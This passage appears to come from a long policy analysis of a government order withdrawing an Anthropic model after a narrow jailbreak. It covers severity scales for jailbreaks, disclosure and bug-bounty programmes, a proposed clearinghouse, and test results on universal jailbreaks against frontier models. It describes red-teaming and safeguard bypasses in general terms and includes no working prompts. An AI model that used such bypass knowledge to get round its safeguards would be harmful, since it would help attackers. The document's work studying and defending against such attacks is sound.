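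The claim about uplift also weakens this side's argument that withdrawing Fable 5 hurts defenders. If Opus 4.8 does the same security work as the bypassed Fable 5, attackers gain nothing from the bypass, but defenders also lost little of that work when Fable 5 went offline, because Opus 4.8 stayed available. Fable 5 was already passing flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Defenders lost more with the withdrawal of Mythos 5, which vetted organisations were using with fewer safeguards. But the bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, and even Zvi, who thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked, sees no reason for including Mythos 5 in the order. The argument from defence is therefore much stronger against withdrawing Mythos 5 than against withdrawing Fable 5.

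### Whether recalls would halt all releases

Anthropic's most widely quoted argument is that recalling models over a narrow potential jailbreak would, if the same standard applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The argument assumes that every current model has narrow jailbreaks, that one is enough for a recall, and that the government treats all developers alike. If all three are true, any model will be recalled once somebody tests it hard enough.

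Herrera and Nolan report that many experts know of no technical fix for jailbreaks, which supports the first premise. But "halt" is too strong, because a recalled model can return after a repair. As a hypothetical example, if testers found a new narrow jailbreak after every 30 days of availability and each repair took 18 days offline, the model would be available for 30 days out of every 48, or about 63% of the time. If testers needed only six days, availability would fall to 25%. Few businesses would build on a product so often unavailable, and a developer might see no point in launching it.

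Officials answer the second premise by saying that they issued the order because Anthropic would not fix the jailbreak or pause access, not because of the jailbreak alone. Under that standard, a company that responded promptly would not face an order. This answer holds only if the developer has time to respond. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes, and it announced its new classifier 18 days after the order. When a repair takes longer than the deadline, the developer can comply only by withdrawing the model, so the standard becomes the one Anthropic objected to.

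Another possible answer is to recall only models that would be dangerous without their safeguards. Most models would then be exempt, since jailbreaking a weak model enables little harm. But the number of strong models is growing, and Anthropic expects other companies to release models with powerful cyber abilities within months of Fable 5. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Exempting those models would spare the rest of the industry, but it would abandon the third premise, equal treatment, and officials would have to explain why the danger justified action against only one company.

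Events since June support a more modest version of Anthropic's argument. The government let Fable 5 return with a classifier aimed at one technique, so officials evidently accepted an imperfect safeguard. Anthropic has since released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, so releases did not halt. But nobody applied a strict standard across the industry, so this does not show that one would have been harmless.

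The more modest worry is that the threat of a recall makes every release slower and every safeguard stricter. One administration official shared this worry and told Politico, in a passage Zvi quotes, that lasting controls would mean every future model "needs to ask the government's permission". At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now know his bureau has ways to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the formally voluntary path in the president's executive order. Moussouris believes all US developers are under pressure to make their safeguards oversensitive so that the government does not single them out.

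### Agree on tests and procedure first

Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, but he objects to how the government reached it. He calls the order a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. He argues that Congress must create a framework with "meaningful standards and a defined process" if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off.

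The case for this position is that Anthropic was judging its own product, while the officials belonged to an administration already in a legal fight with the company. Neither had an accepted measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and no neutral body had published findings that both accepted. Even if one of them was right about Fable 5, the next developer could not have learned from the episode what it must do to keep a model online.

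In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, illustrates the problem with an imaginary country that has a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A company there releases a cancer drug that puts a handful of patients in hospital. The company replies that such side effects are common and the drug will save millions. The government bans it indefinitely, and nobody can tell whether it wants a remedy for this side effect, a cure for all side effects or an apology. The company's defence may be correct, but it persuades nobody because the two sides had not agreed beforehand on how much harm was acceptable. The comparison makes the government's case look stronger in one respect, because the drug harmed patients, whereas nobody has identified a victim of the Fable 5 bypass.

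Kessler's testimony gives critics of the procedure some of their best evidence. He confirmed that the order had no interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but a letter like the one Anthropic received does not need their formal approval. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy in private letters to single companies. As a modest remedy, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, an article on the legal site Just Security, proposes that the Commerce Department publish the threat it saw, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models have the same weakness.

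In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Justin Hendrix puts part of the blame on Trump's first executive order on AI, which in January 2025 scrapped a Biden-era plan for the Commerce Department to collect developers' test results on powerful dual-use models. With such results from several companies, officials might have been able to tell whether Fable 5 was unusual.

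Anthropic agrees with much of this. It wrote on 30 June that developers have no shared standard for which jailbreaks to treat as urgent, and that governments have none for when to act. It also wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bracy that independent tests are needed because companies' blog posts about their own testing are not enough.

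A better procedure would not have settled what to do on 12 June, however, because tests take time and the model must be either available or withdrawn while they run. Whoever writes the procedure has to choose which, and Sacks and Anthropic disagree about that choice. Agreed tests can shorten the period of doubt, and a fixed default at least lets companies plan for it.

### A rule for comparing the costs

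A simple rule makes the disagreement more exact. It compares the harm that a developer can expect if the model stays up during a repair with the cost of taking it down. It has five inputs:

- *p* is the added chance per day of serious harm if the model stays available, given the other tools that attackers already have.
- *C* is the cost of that harm.
- *T* is the number of days the repair takes.
- *V* is the value lost for each day the model is offline, including the work that defenders cannot do.
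- *D* is the one-off cost of disruption, such as software that stops working and customers who leave.

The developer should withdraw the model during the repair if

*p* × *C* × *T* > *V* × *T* + *D*

The table shows the rule applied to two cases, one per column, that differ only in the daily chance of harm. Every figure is invented except the 18 days, which is how long Fable 5's repair took.

| | Higher chance of harm | Lower chance of harm |
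|---|---|---|
| Added chance of serious harm per day (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cost of that harm (*C*) | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Days to repair (*T*) | 18 | 18 |
| Expected harm if the model stays up | $900 million | $90 million |
| Value lost at $20 million a day (*V* × *T*) | $360 million | $360 million |
| Cost of disruption (*D*) | $90 million | $90 million |
| Total cost of withdrawal | $450 million | $450 million |
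| Result | Withdraw | Keep available |

With these figures, the answer changes when the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 2,000. Two people who agree on every other input could still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks an attack is ten times as likely as the other does. Both chances are small and would be hard to tell apart with a few days of testing.

Whether withdrawal is worthwhile depends partly on how long the repair takes. In the higher-risk case, each day offline avoids $50 million of expected harm and costs $20 million in lost value, a net gain of $30 million. Withdrawal therefore takes three days to make up for the $90 million of disruption. If the developer can finish the repair sooner, it does better to leave the model available. This is a difficulty for Sacks, who called the problem serious but easy to resolve, because an easier repair weakens the case for withdrawing the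 model in the meantime.

Moussouris's position is at the other extreme. If no worthwhile repair exists, there is no end date, and the one-off disruption matters less as time passes. The comparison then depends on whether the daily expected harm exceeds the daily value, which amounts to asking whether the model should be on the market at all.

### Which inputs each side disputes

Anthropic and the officials disagree mainly about *p*, the added chance of harm. The officials believed that the bypass gave access to abilities close to those of Mythos 5, which would make *p* substantial. Anthropic believes it gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models. If Anthropic is right, *p* is close to zero, and even a very large *C* does not justify withdrawal. Amodei's comparison with a nuclear bomb concerns *C* and does not address whether this bypass made such harm more likely, though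 officials understandably took it as a reason for caution.

The security researchers give the most weight to *V*, which they measure by the flaws that defenders fail to find while the model is offline. A company's sales figures don't measure this loss. *V* should cover only what the withdrawn model offers beyond the next best one. Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout, so *V* is lower for Fable 5 than a total shutdown would suggest. It is higher for Mythos 5, which had no close substitute for its vetted users. A developer or official should therefore apply the rule to each product separately. The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards added no obvious risk from Mythos 5, so even someone who accepts the officials' estimate for Fable 5 could keep Mythos 5 available. Officials who were also worried about which organisations had access to Mythos 5 would need to assess that risk separately.

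Opponents of the order also give *D* a high value. Anthropic had filed to go public, and Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that lasting controls would be bad news for US technology firms in general. Officials can reply that a company that releases a risky product should expect to pay for a recall, and that counting its lost revenue in full would make the largest products the hardest to withdraw.

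Rozenshtein and others who want a procedure could accept the rule but still object to applying it in June, because nearly every estimate available then came from a party with something to gain or lose. An agreed test would be a better source for *p*, and an agreed procedure would stop each side from choosing the figure that suits it.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Anthropic earns the revenue from an available model, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on people who may never have used it. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore tend to keep a risky model available for too long. Officials have the opposite incentive, because the public will blame them far more readily for an attack than for a flaw that a hospital failed to find. They also answer to American voters. The British MP Al Carns, whom Bracy quotes,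 said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying, testing or piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Their losses belong in *V*, but officials in Washington had little reason to count them.

The rule also leaves out the effect of each decision on later ones. Zvi thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down, even though he considered the request baseless, so that developers get used to complying first and arguing afterwards, because a later request may be a good one. He makes an exception for a case in which officials plainly know that there is no jailbreak and want the model permanently withdrawn. With the invented figures above, a two-day pause would cost $130 million and avoid at most $100 million of expected harm. It would fail the rule even in the higher-risk case, so Zvi's argument depends entirely on the value of getting developers into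 the habit of complying.

The precedent set by a withdrawal can also be a reason against it. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that unpredictable government action could lead developers to keep more models in-house and to talk less with officials about possible vulnerabilities. If a withdrawal makes companies less willing to disclose weaknesses, the next dangerous one will be harder to find. Nobody can reliably measure how much precedent favours withdrawal or weighs against it.

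Finally, nobody knows *p*, because there is no long record of jailbroken frontier models from which to calculate it. One response is to average over the possible values. With the figures above, someone unsure whether the daily chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 should withdraw the model if they put more than about 44% probability on 1 in 1,000. Sacks's side would object that an average is the wrong guide when one outcome is a catastrophe. But caution does not clearly favour withdrawal, since a flaw that defenders miss while the model is offline could also lead to a catastrophe.

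Zvi proposes an experiment that could narrow the range. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who did not know where the flaw was would then try to exploit it, some with the bypassed Fable 5 and others with the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the officials' estimate would be hard to defend. Anthropic's published comparison is an easier test because it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which weaker models could also find.

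## How the seriousness of a weakness is judged, and by whom

An experiment like the one Zvi proposed would show how much one jailbreak helps an attacker. Developers and officials also need a common scale to agree on which jailbreaks are urgent, and they had none when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic outlined one on 30 June 2026 and published a longer draft in early July under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners are helping to write it.

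### How the scale works

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. A grader reaches a level in four steps:

1. Score the capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. If the score is zero, stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.
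2. Otherwise, score its breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.
3. Add the four scores to get a provisional level.
4. Decide whether the provisional level understates the real danger. The grader may raise it but may not lower it.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | What an attacker can do that other available tools do not allow | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
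| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and in many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

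Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak can therefore be very hard to use and still produce work that helps an experienced hacker. The gain is smaller if the model mixes good answers with bad ones, because the attacker then needs an expert to sort them.

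Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by the same factor. If every extra point tripled the danger, for example, a jailbreak that scored two points more than another would be nine times as dangerous, whichever axes the points came from. Multiplication also explains why a grader who finds zero capability gain stops there. If the attacker gains nothing, the other factors are multiplied by zero, so the danger is zero no matter how easy or well known the technique is. However, Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", and the points are judgements rather than measurements.

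A grader can raise a level when the sum understates how serious a jailbreak is. A narrow, unreliable jailbreak would get a low total even if, the one time it worked, it revealed an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of people use. Anthropic says such an output could justify a higher level by itself. A grader may also raise the level when there is no quick fix, or when the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another that has not been fixed.

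Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its three hypothetical cases, both set that month, a jailbroken model finds the flaw, which Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could do at the time. The attacker gains a great deal, so the jailbreak gets a serious rating. In the third case, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

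### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models matters so much because of the stop at zero. Its staff tested whether less capable models could find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Anthropic names three that could: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. For the one vulnerability where Fable 5 had also demonstrated an exploit, Anthropic says that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It lists eight models: the three above, four older or smaller Claude models and GPT-5.4.

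If those results are right and cover everything the technique can unlock, the capability gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0. The grader then doesn't score the other three axes, where the bypass would have rated as more serious. Its breadth, for example, was above zero because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also argued to officials in June that the technique's simplicity was a reason not to worry, but on Anthropic's scale, simplicity makes a jailbreak more serious unless the capability gain is zero.

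Discoverability is harder to score because the draft's criteria conflict in this case. Amazon is a trusted reporter and did not publish its method, which suggests a score of zero. But if the method was simple enough for others to find quickly, it was effectively public, which calls for the full score. A grader who scored the capability gain at one instead of zero would therefore have to settle the discoverability score, which could change the level considerably.

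The most direct evidence against the zero rating would be a vulnerability that the bypassed Fable 5 finds and widely available models miss. Anthropic's comparison could not reveal one, because it began with flaws from the report that Fable 5 had already found, and Amazon's researchers had used only known or planted flaws. The scale rates what a jailbreak makes possible, which may be more than its discoverer tried.

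A difference in reliability would also matter. Anthropic reported which models could find the flaws, but not how many attempts each needed or how many false alarms each raised. If Opus 4.8 found a flaw once in fifty attempts and Fable 5 found it every time, an attacker would gain something from Fable 5, even though both models could find it. It also matters whether testers used the rival models as sold to the public. If they had to get past a rival's safeguards first, the rival is a weaker baseline, because an ordinary attacker would have to do so too.

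The evidence for the exploit demonstration is strong, since eight models from three companies reproduced it. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. It supports a zero for the flaws in Amazon's report but doesn't show what the technique could have found in unfamiliar software.

### When rivals set the baseline

The Log4Shell example shows why a baseline should be able to change. A model that refuses to discuss a flaw every scanner detects protects nobody and hinders people trying to repair old systems. The Frontier Model Forum likewise expects that some of today's advanced cyber abilities may become ordinary defensive practice.

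But a baseline set by whatever rivals offer can also lower everyone's standards over time. Suppose each new model gives attackers 10% more help than the best one already available, and everybody treats a 10% gain as minor. After ten releases, attackers have about 2.6 times as much help as they started with, although nobody approved an increase of more than 10%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". It also warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and it leaves the choice between the two baselines open.

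Anthropic compares Fable 5 with rival models both to score the severity of a bypass and to decide what the model should block. It wants to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. So as rivals improve, Anthropic has reason to block less, and any bypass of the remaining blocks gets a lower severity score.

A jailbreak of one company's model could be judged less severe if a rival model that anyone can jailbreak cheaply counts as a widely available tool. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, describes running the same tests on four leading models to see what breaking their safeguards would cost an attacker. Breaking the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Anthropic's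 draft compares a jailbreak with "publicly deployed resources" but does not specify whether these include a jailbroken rival.

Developers can also reach the wrong answer collectively even when each one's rating is correct. Suppose five developers' models share a weakness. Each developer can truthfully say that repairing its own model would leave attackers with four others, so each rates the jailbreak's seriousness as zero and leaves it alone. But if all five made the repair, attackers would lose the ability altogether.

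The scoring method in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, avoids part of this problem. 0DIN runs a bug bounty for AI models and scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors they affect, how many subjects they work on and how dangerous the outputs are. A technique that works on five companies' models therefore scores higher than one that works on a single model. Under Anthropic's draft, the availability of the same help from four rivals would lower the score. A weakness of 0DIN's method is that a dangerous output can score highly even if anyone could have found it in a library.

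Graders could publish both an attacker's gain over today's tools and the gain over a fixed set of tools from a stated date. The first figure matters most to a developer deciding whether to withdraw a model this week, because it shows what withdrawal would deny an attacker. The second would show how far the whole industry had advanced since that date, and would give governments a reason to seek a joint repair even when no single company's jailbreak looked serious.

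### What software's severity score got wrong

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, welcomes the comparison. It credits CVSS with giving vendors, customers and regulators a shared language, but warns that organisations then used the scores to decide what to repair first. The scores are poorly suited to this because they measure how bad a flaw could be in theory, without accounting for whether anyone is exploiting it, whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet or how much the organisation depends on that machine.

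Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision framework that considers such factors.

Anthropic's draft avoids some of these faults. It scores how easily an attacker can obtain and use a technique, so its ratings reflect the likelihood of an attack more closely. But none of its four axes records whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. Anthropic's 30 June post gave active use against power grids or banking systems as an example of the most severe class, so a grader would presumably use the authority to raise the level in such a case.

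The developer of a hosted model is unusually well placed to find out whether anyone has used a reported technique. A software vendor often cannot see what attackers do on its customers' machines, but Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days and could search it for signs of the technique. Finding none would not prove that nobody had used it, because attackers might have varied their wording, but it would be better evidence about the daily chance of harm than an estimate based on the technique alone.

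Resilient Cyber's other main criticism is that the draft ignores what a model is connected to. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. This omission is serious for the person running the chatbot, but less serious for a developer deciding whether to withdraw a model from everyone, because an attacker can open an account and connect the model to any tools they like.

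A severity level also does not determine what a developer should do. Anthropic says that for the most severe jailbreaks it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and that it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. In its 30 June post, the company named no level at which it would take a model offline. If the scale had existed on 12 June, the two sides could have argued about a numerical rating instead of a verbal description, but agreeing on a rating would not have settled whether Fable 5 should stay online.

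### Who does the grading

Anthropic wrote most of the rules others would use to judge its products, just after a dispute in which it had argued that other models could do the same things. The scale in those rules favors Anthropic, because that argument produces a zero on it. This does not make the scale wrong, since uplift is sensible to measure and security researchers with no stake in Anthropic had made the same argument. The rule against lowering a provisional level also limits a developer's ability to excuse itself, but it applies only after the grader has scored the axes. When scoring them, a developer that wants a low rating can choose the comparison tools and conclude that the capability gain is zero.

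Resilient Cyber argues that a framework owned by the companies under evaluation will lack credibility. It proposes moving the framework to a body such as OWASP, a security standards organisation that is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Its author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The move would therefore give outsiders a vote while keeping the companies involved.

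The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would give the job to the government. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) appeared on 26 June, before Anthropic's outline. It recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and grade them on four axes:

- *Universality* is whether the technique works for one prompt, for many in one field or across several fields.
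- *Depth* is whether it works for a single exchange, for a longer conversation or while the model carries out a long task by itself.
- *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is already available to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
- *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

Anthropic's draft has no equivalent of depth. Depth matters because a real intrusion takes many steps, and a jailbreak that fails after one answer gives an attacker far less than one that lasts through hours of autonomous work. The agencies would also try each technique on many companies' models, so they could find a weakness that the whole industry shares. A company grading only itself has little reason to look for one.

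Government graders would have their own conflicts of interest. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic in June, and an agency that also conducts hacking operations may prefer to keep a useful technique secret. CNAS's proposal would be more convincing if someone outside the agencies could review their grades. Even without that review, it would have improved on what happened in June, when the government said it had evaluated the risk but published nothing others could check.

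So far, the industry has moved further than the government. On 10 November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. The system covers capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), and these categories closely resemble Anthropic's axes. The Forum's backing matters because its members include OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to its *Publications* page. But the proposal comes from an industry body, so the companies being evaluated would still be writing the rules.

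Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If that body takes over the scale, the objection to companies grading themselves will still apply unless outsiders have real power in it.

### How outsiders report a jailbreak

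No one can judge how serious a jailbreak is unless it is reported to them. Amazon could call Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive could raise the matter with the Treasury secretary. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains that an independent researcher has far fewer options. Rich Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

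They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google has said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users complain about an answer but not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI gives an email address for safety reports. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

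OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company must first accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement and submits findings for grading against criteria the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher whose technique works on several companies' models may be unable to warn the other companies.

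Some secrecy is justified, because a published jailbreak helps attackers until the developer repairs it. That reason weakens after the repair, yet the agreements have no end date. Security researchers traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months and then published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that in practice the agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public.

Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, so a non-disclosure agreement can lower the rating of the finding it covers. This is reasonable if the technique is hard to find, but if it is easy, others will find it anyway, and the low score reflects only that one person has kept it confidential.

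Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It runs on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other affected companies. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of pressure after the export controls, since its channel for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons remains closed. Another possible reason for the difference is that leaked instructions for a weapon are harder to counter than a leaked software flaw, which somebody can patch. That could justify keeping the instructions secret indefinitely, but not concealing that a jailbreak existed.

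Developers also grade the severity of the weaknesses reported to them, and they have a reason to grade low because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warn that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue the developer for negligence, which gives companies a reason not to acknowledge a report at all. Even Gleave, who has contacts at most of the large developers, says they listen but contest the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and do not promise to act.

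### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They also want non-disclosure agreements to let researchers notify governments and other affected developers. They propose that a researcher who disputes a grade be able to appeal to an independent expert, and that a company need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert and count each such case in published statistics. The appeal is the most useful of these changes for a disputed safeguard, because it makes systematic undergrading visible without forcing a company to reveal any technique.

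In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would have four functions:

- It would take in reports throughout the year, after checking who the submitters are.
- It would grade them against a standard that all the developers had helped to write, with specialists to check whether dangerous-looking outputs are accurate.
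- It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a repair.
- After the embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that developers support, and release figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how quickly each company repairs them.

Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has received reports of software flaws, arranged repairs across vendors and coordinated publication since 1988. No vendor can indefinitely suppress a finding reported to the center. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

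A clearinghouse would be an obvious target for theft because it would hold working jailbreaks for the world's most capable models. Money from developers could also influence its grades, though less directly than when developers grade themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in such a system, because organisations like FAR.AI could expect more work and influence under it. These are not strong reasons to prefer the present arrangement, under which frustrated researchers sometimes post working techniques on social media.

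If a clearinghouse had been in place in June 2026, Anthropic and the government would have received Amazon's findings at the same time, in writing, with a severity grade from someone who worked for neither. The dispute over what evidence Anthropic had seen would probably not have arisen. The five other companies that called officials could have used the same channel, and everyone would know by now whether they had found anything different. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse that the president's June order sets up among federal agencies. That covers what Anthropic chooses to pass on, so a researcher who disagrees with the company about whether a jailbreak is significant would still need an independent way to report it.

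## How well safeguards hold, and what stricter ones cost

Reporting a jailbreak is useful only if the developer can then fix it. David Sacks called the Fable 5 problem easy to resolve. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticize how developers treat reports, agree that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But according to press accounts from June, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Meeting that demand would also require blocking techniques that nobody has reported yet, which no developer has shown it can do.

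### What testing before release found

Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that none found a universal jailbreak. At launch the company also described a test in which an outside partner asked Fable 5 for help planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of the requests, whether the partner asked plainly or used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

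Amazon's researchers still found a bypass within days of the launch. This is compatible with the earlier testers' result, because those testers were mainly looking for universal jailbreaks and the bypass was a narrow one. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it concentrates on universal jailbreaks because meaningful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. A search that finds no universal jailbreaks doesn't show how many narrow ones exist.

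A public launch also brings far more testing than any developer can arrange. If 10,000 curious users each spend six minutes trying to get past the safeguards, that adds up to 1,000 hours, about as much as Anthropic's bug bounty before launch.

When Anthropic released a successor a few months later, it said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5. This is stronger evidence than the pre-launch tests because the public had by then used the model for months, and anyone could report a jailbreak. However, Anthropic grades the reports itself, and "critical" is its highest severity level, so the statement does not rule out serious jailbreaks at lower levels.

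### How long experts need

UK AISI, which tests several companies' models and sells none of its own, has the longest record of such tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the one with the stronger safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours across model generations. That is rapid progress, but several hours is still a short time for a criminal group or a state. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

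In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, its researchers spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem.

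UK AISI tested the safeguards on the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several rounds, and OpenAI changed them in response each time. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks reported to it, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

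An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than these times. OpenAI let the testers read its safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and told them immediately how its classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers get none of this, and they risk losing their accounts if they keep trying. A skilled outsider might need days or weeks where UK AISI needed hours, but nobody has published a measurement of the difference.

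OpenAI's internal testing shows how a repair can succeed and still leave the wider problem unsolved. The company spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| GPT-5.6 Sol on the cybersecurity tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
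| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The original safeguards stopped most of the jailbreak's effect, and the improved safeguards stopped all of it, but UK AISI was still finding other universal jailbreaks in the same model.

### The test of Astra

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart (88.4–94.4% for Astra and 53.9–64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol), so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

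The way OpenAI built the test explains part of it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly on them, and Astra might do worse on prompts designed to beat Astra. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also tested the models without the classifiers that accompany them in the product, so the 8.5% is the failure rate of one layer of safeguards, and the complete system should let less through.

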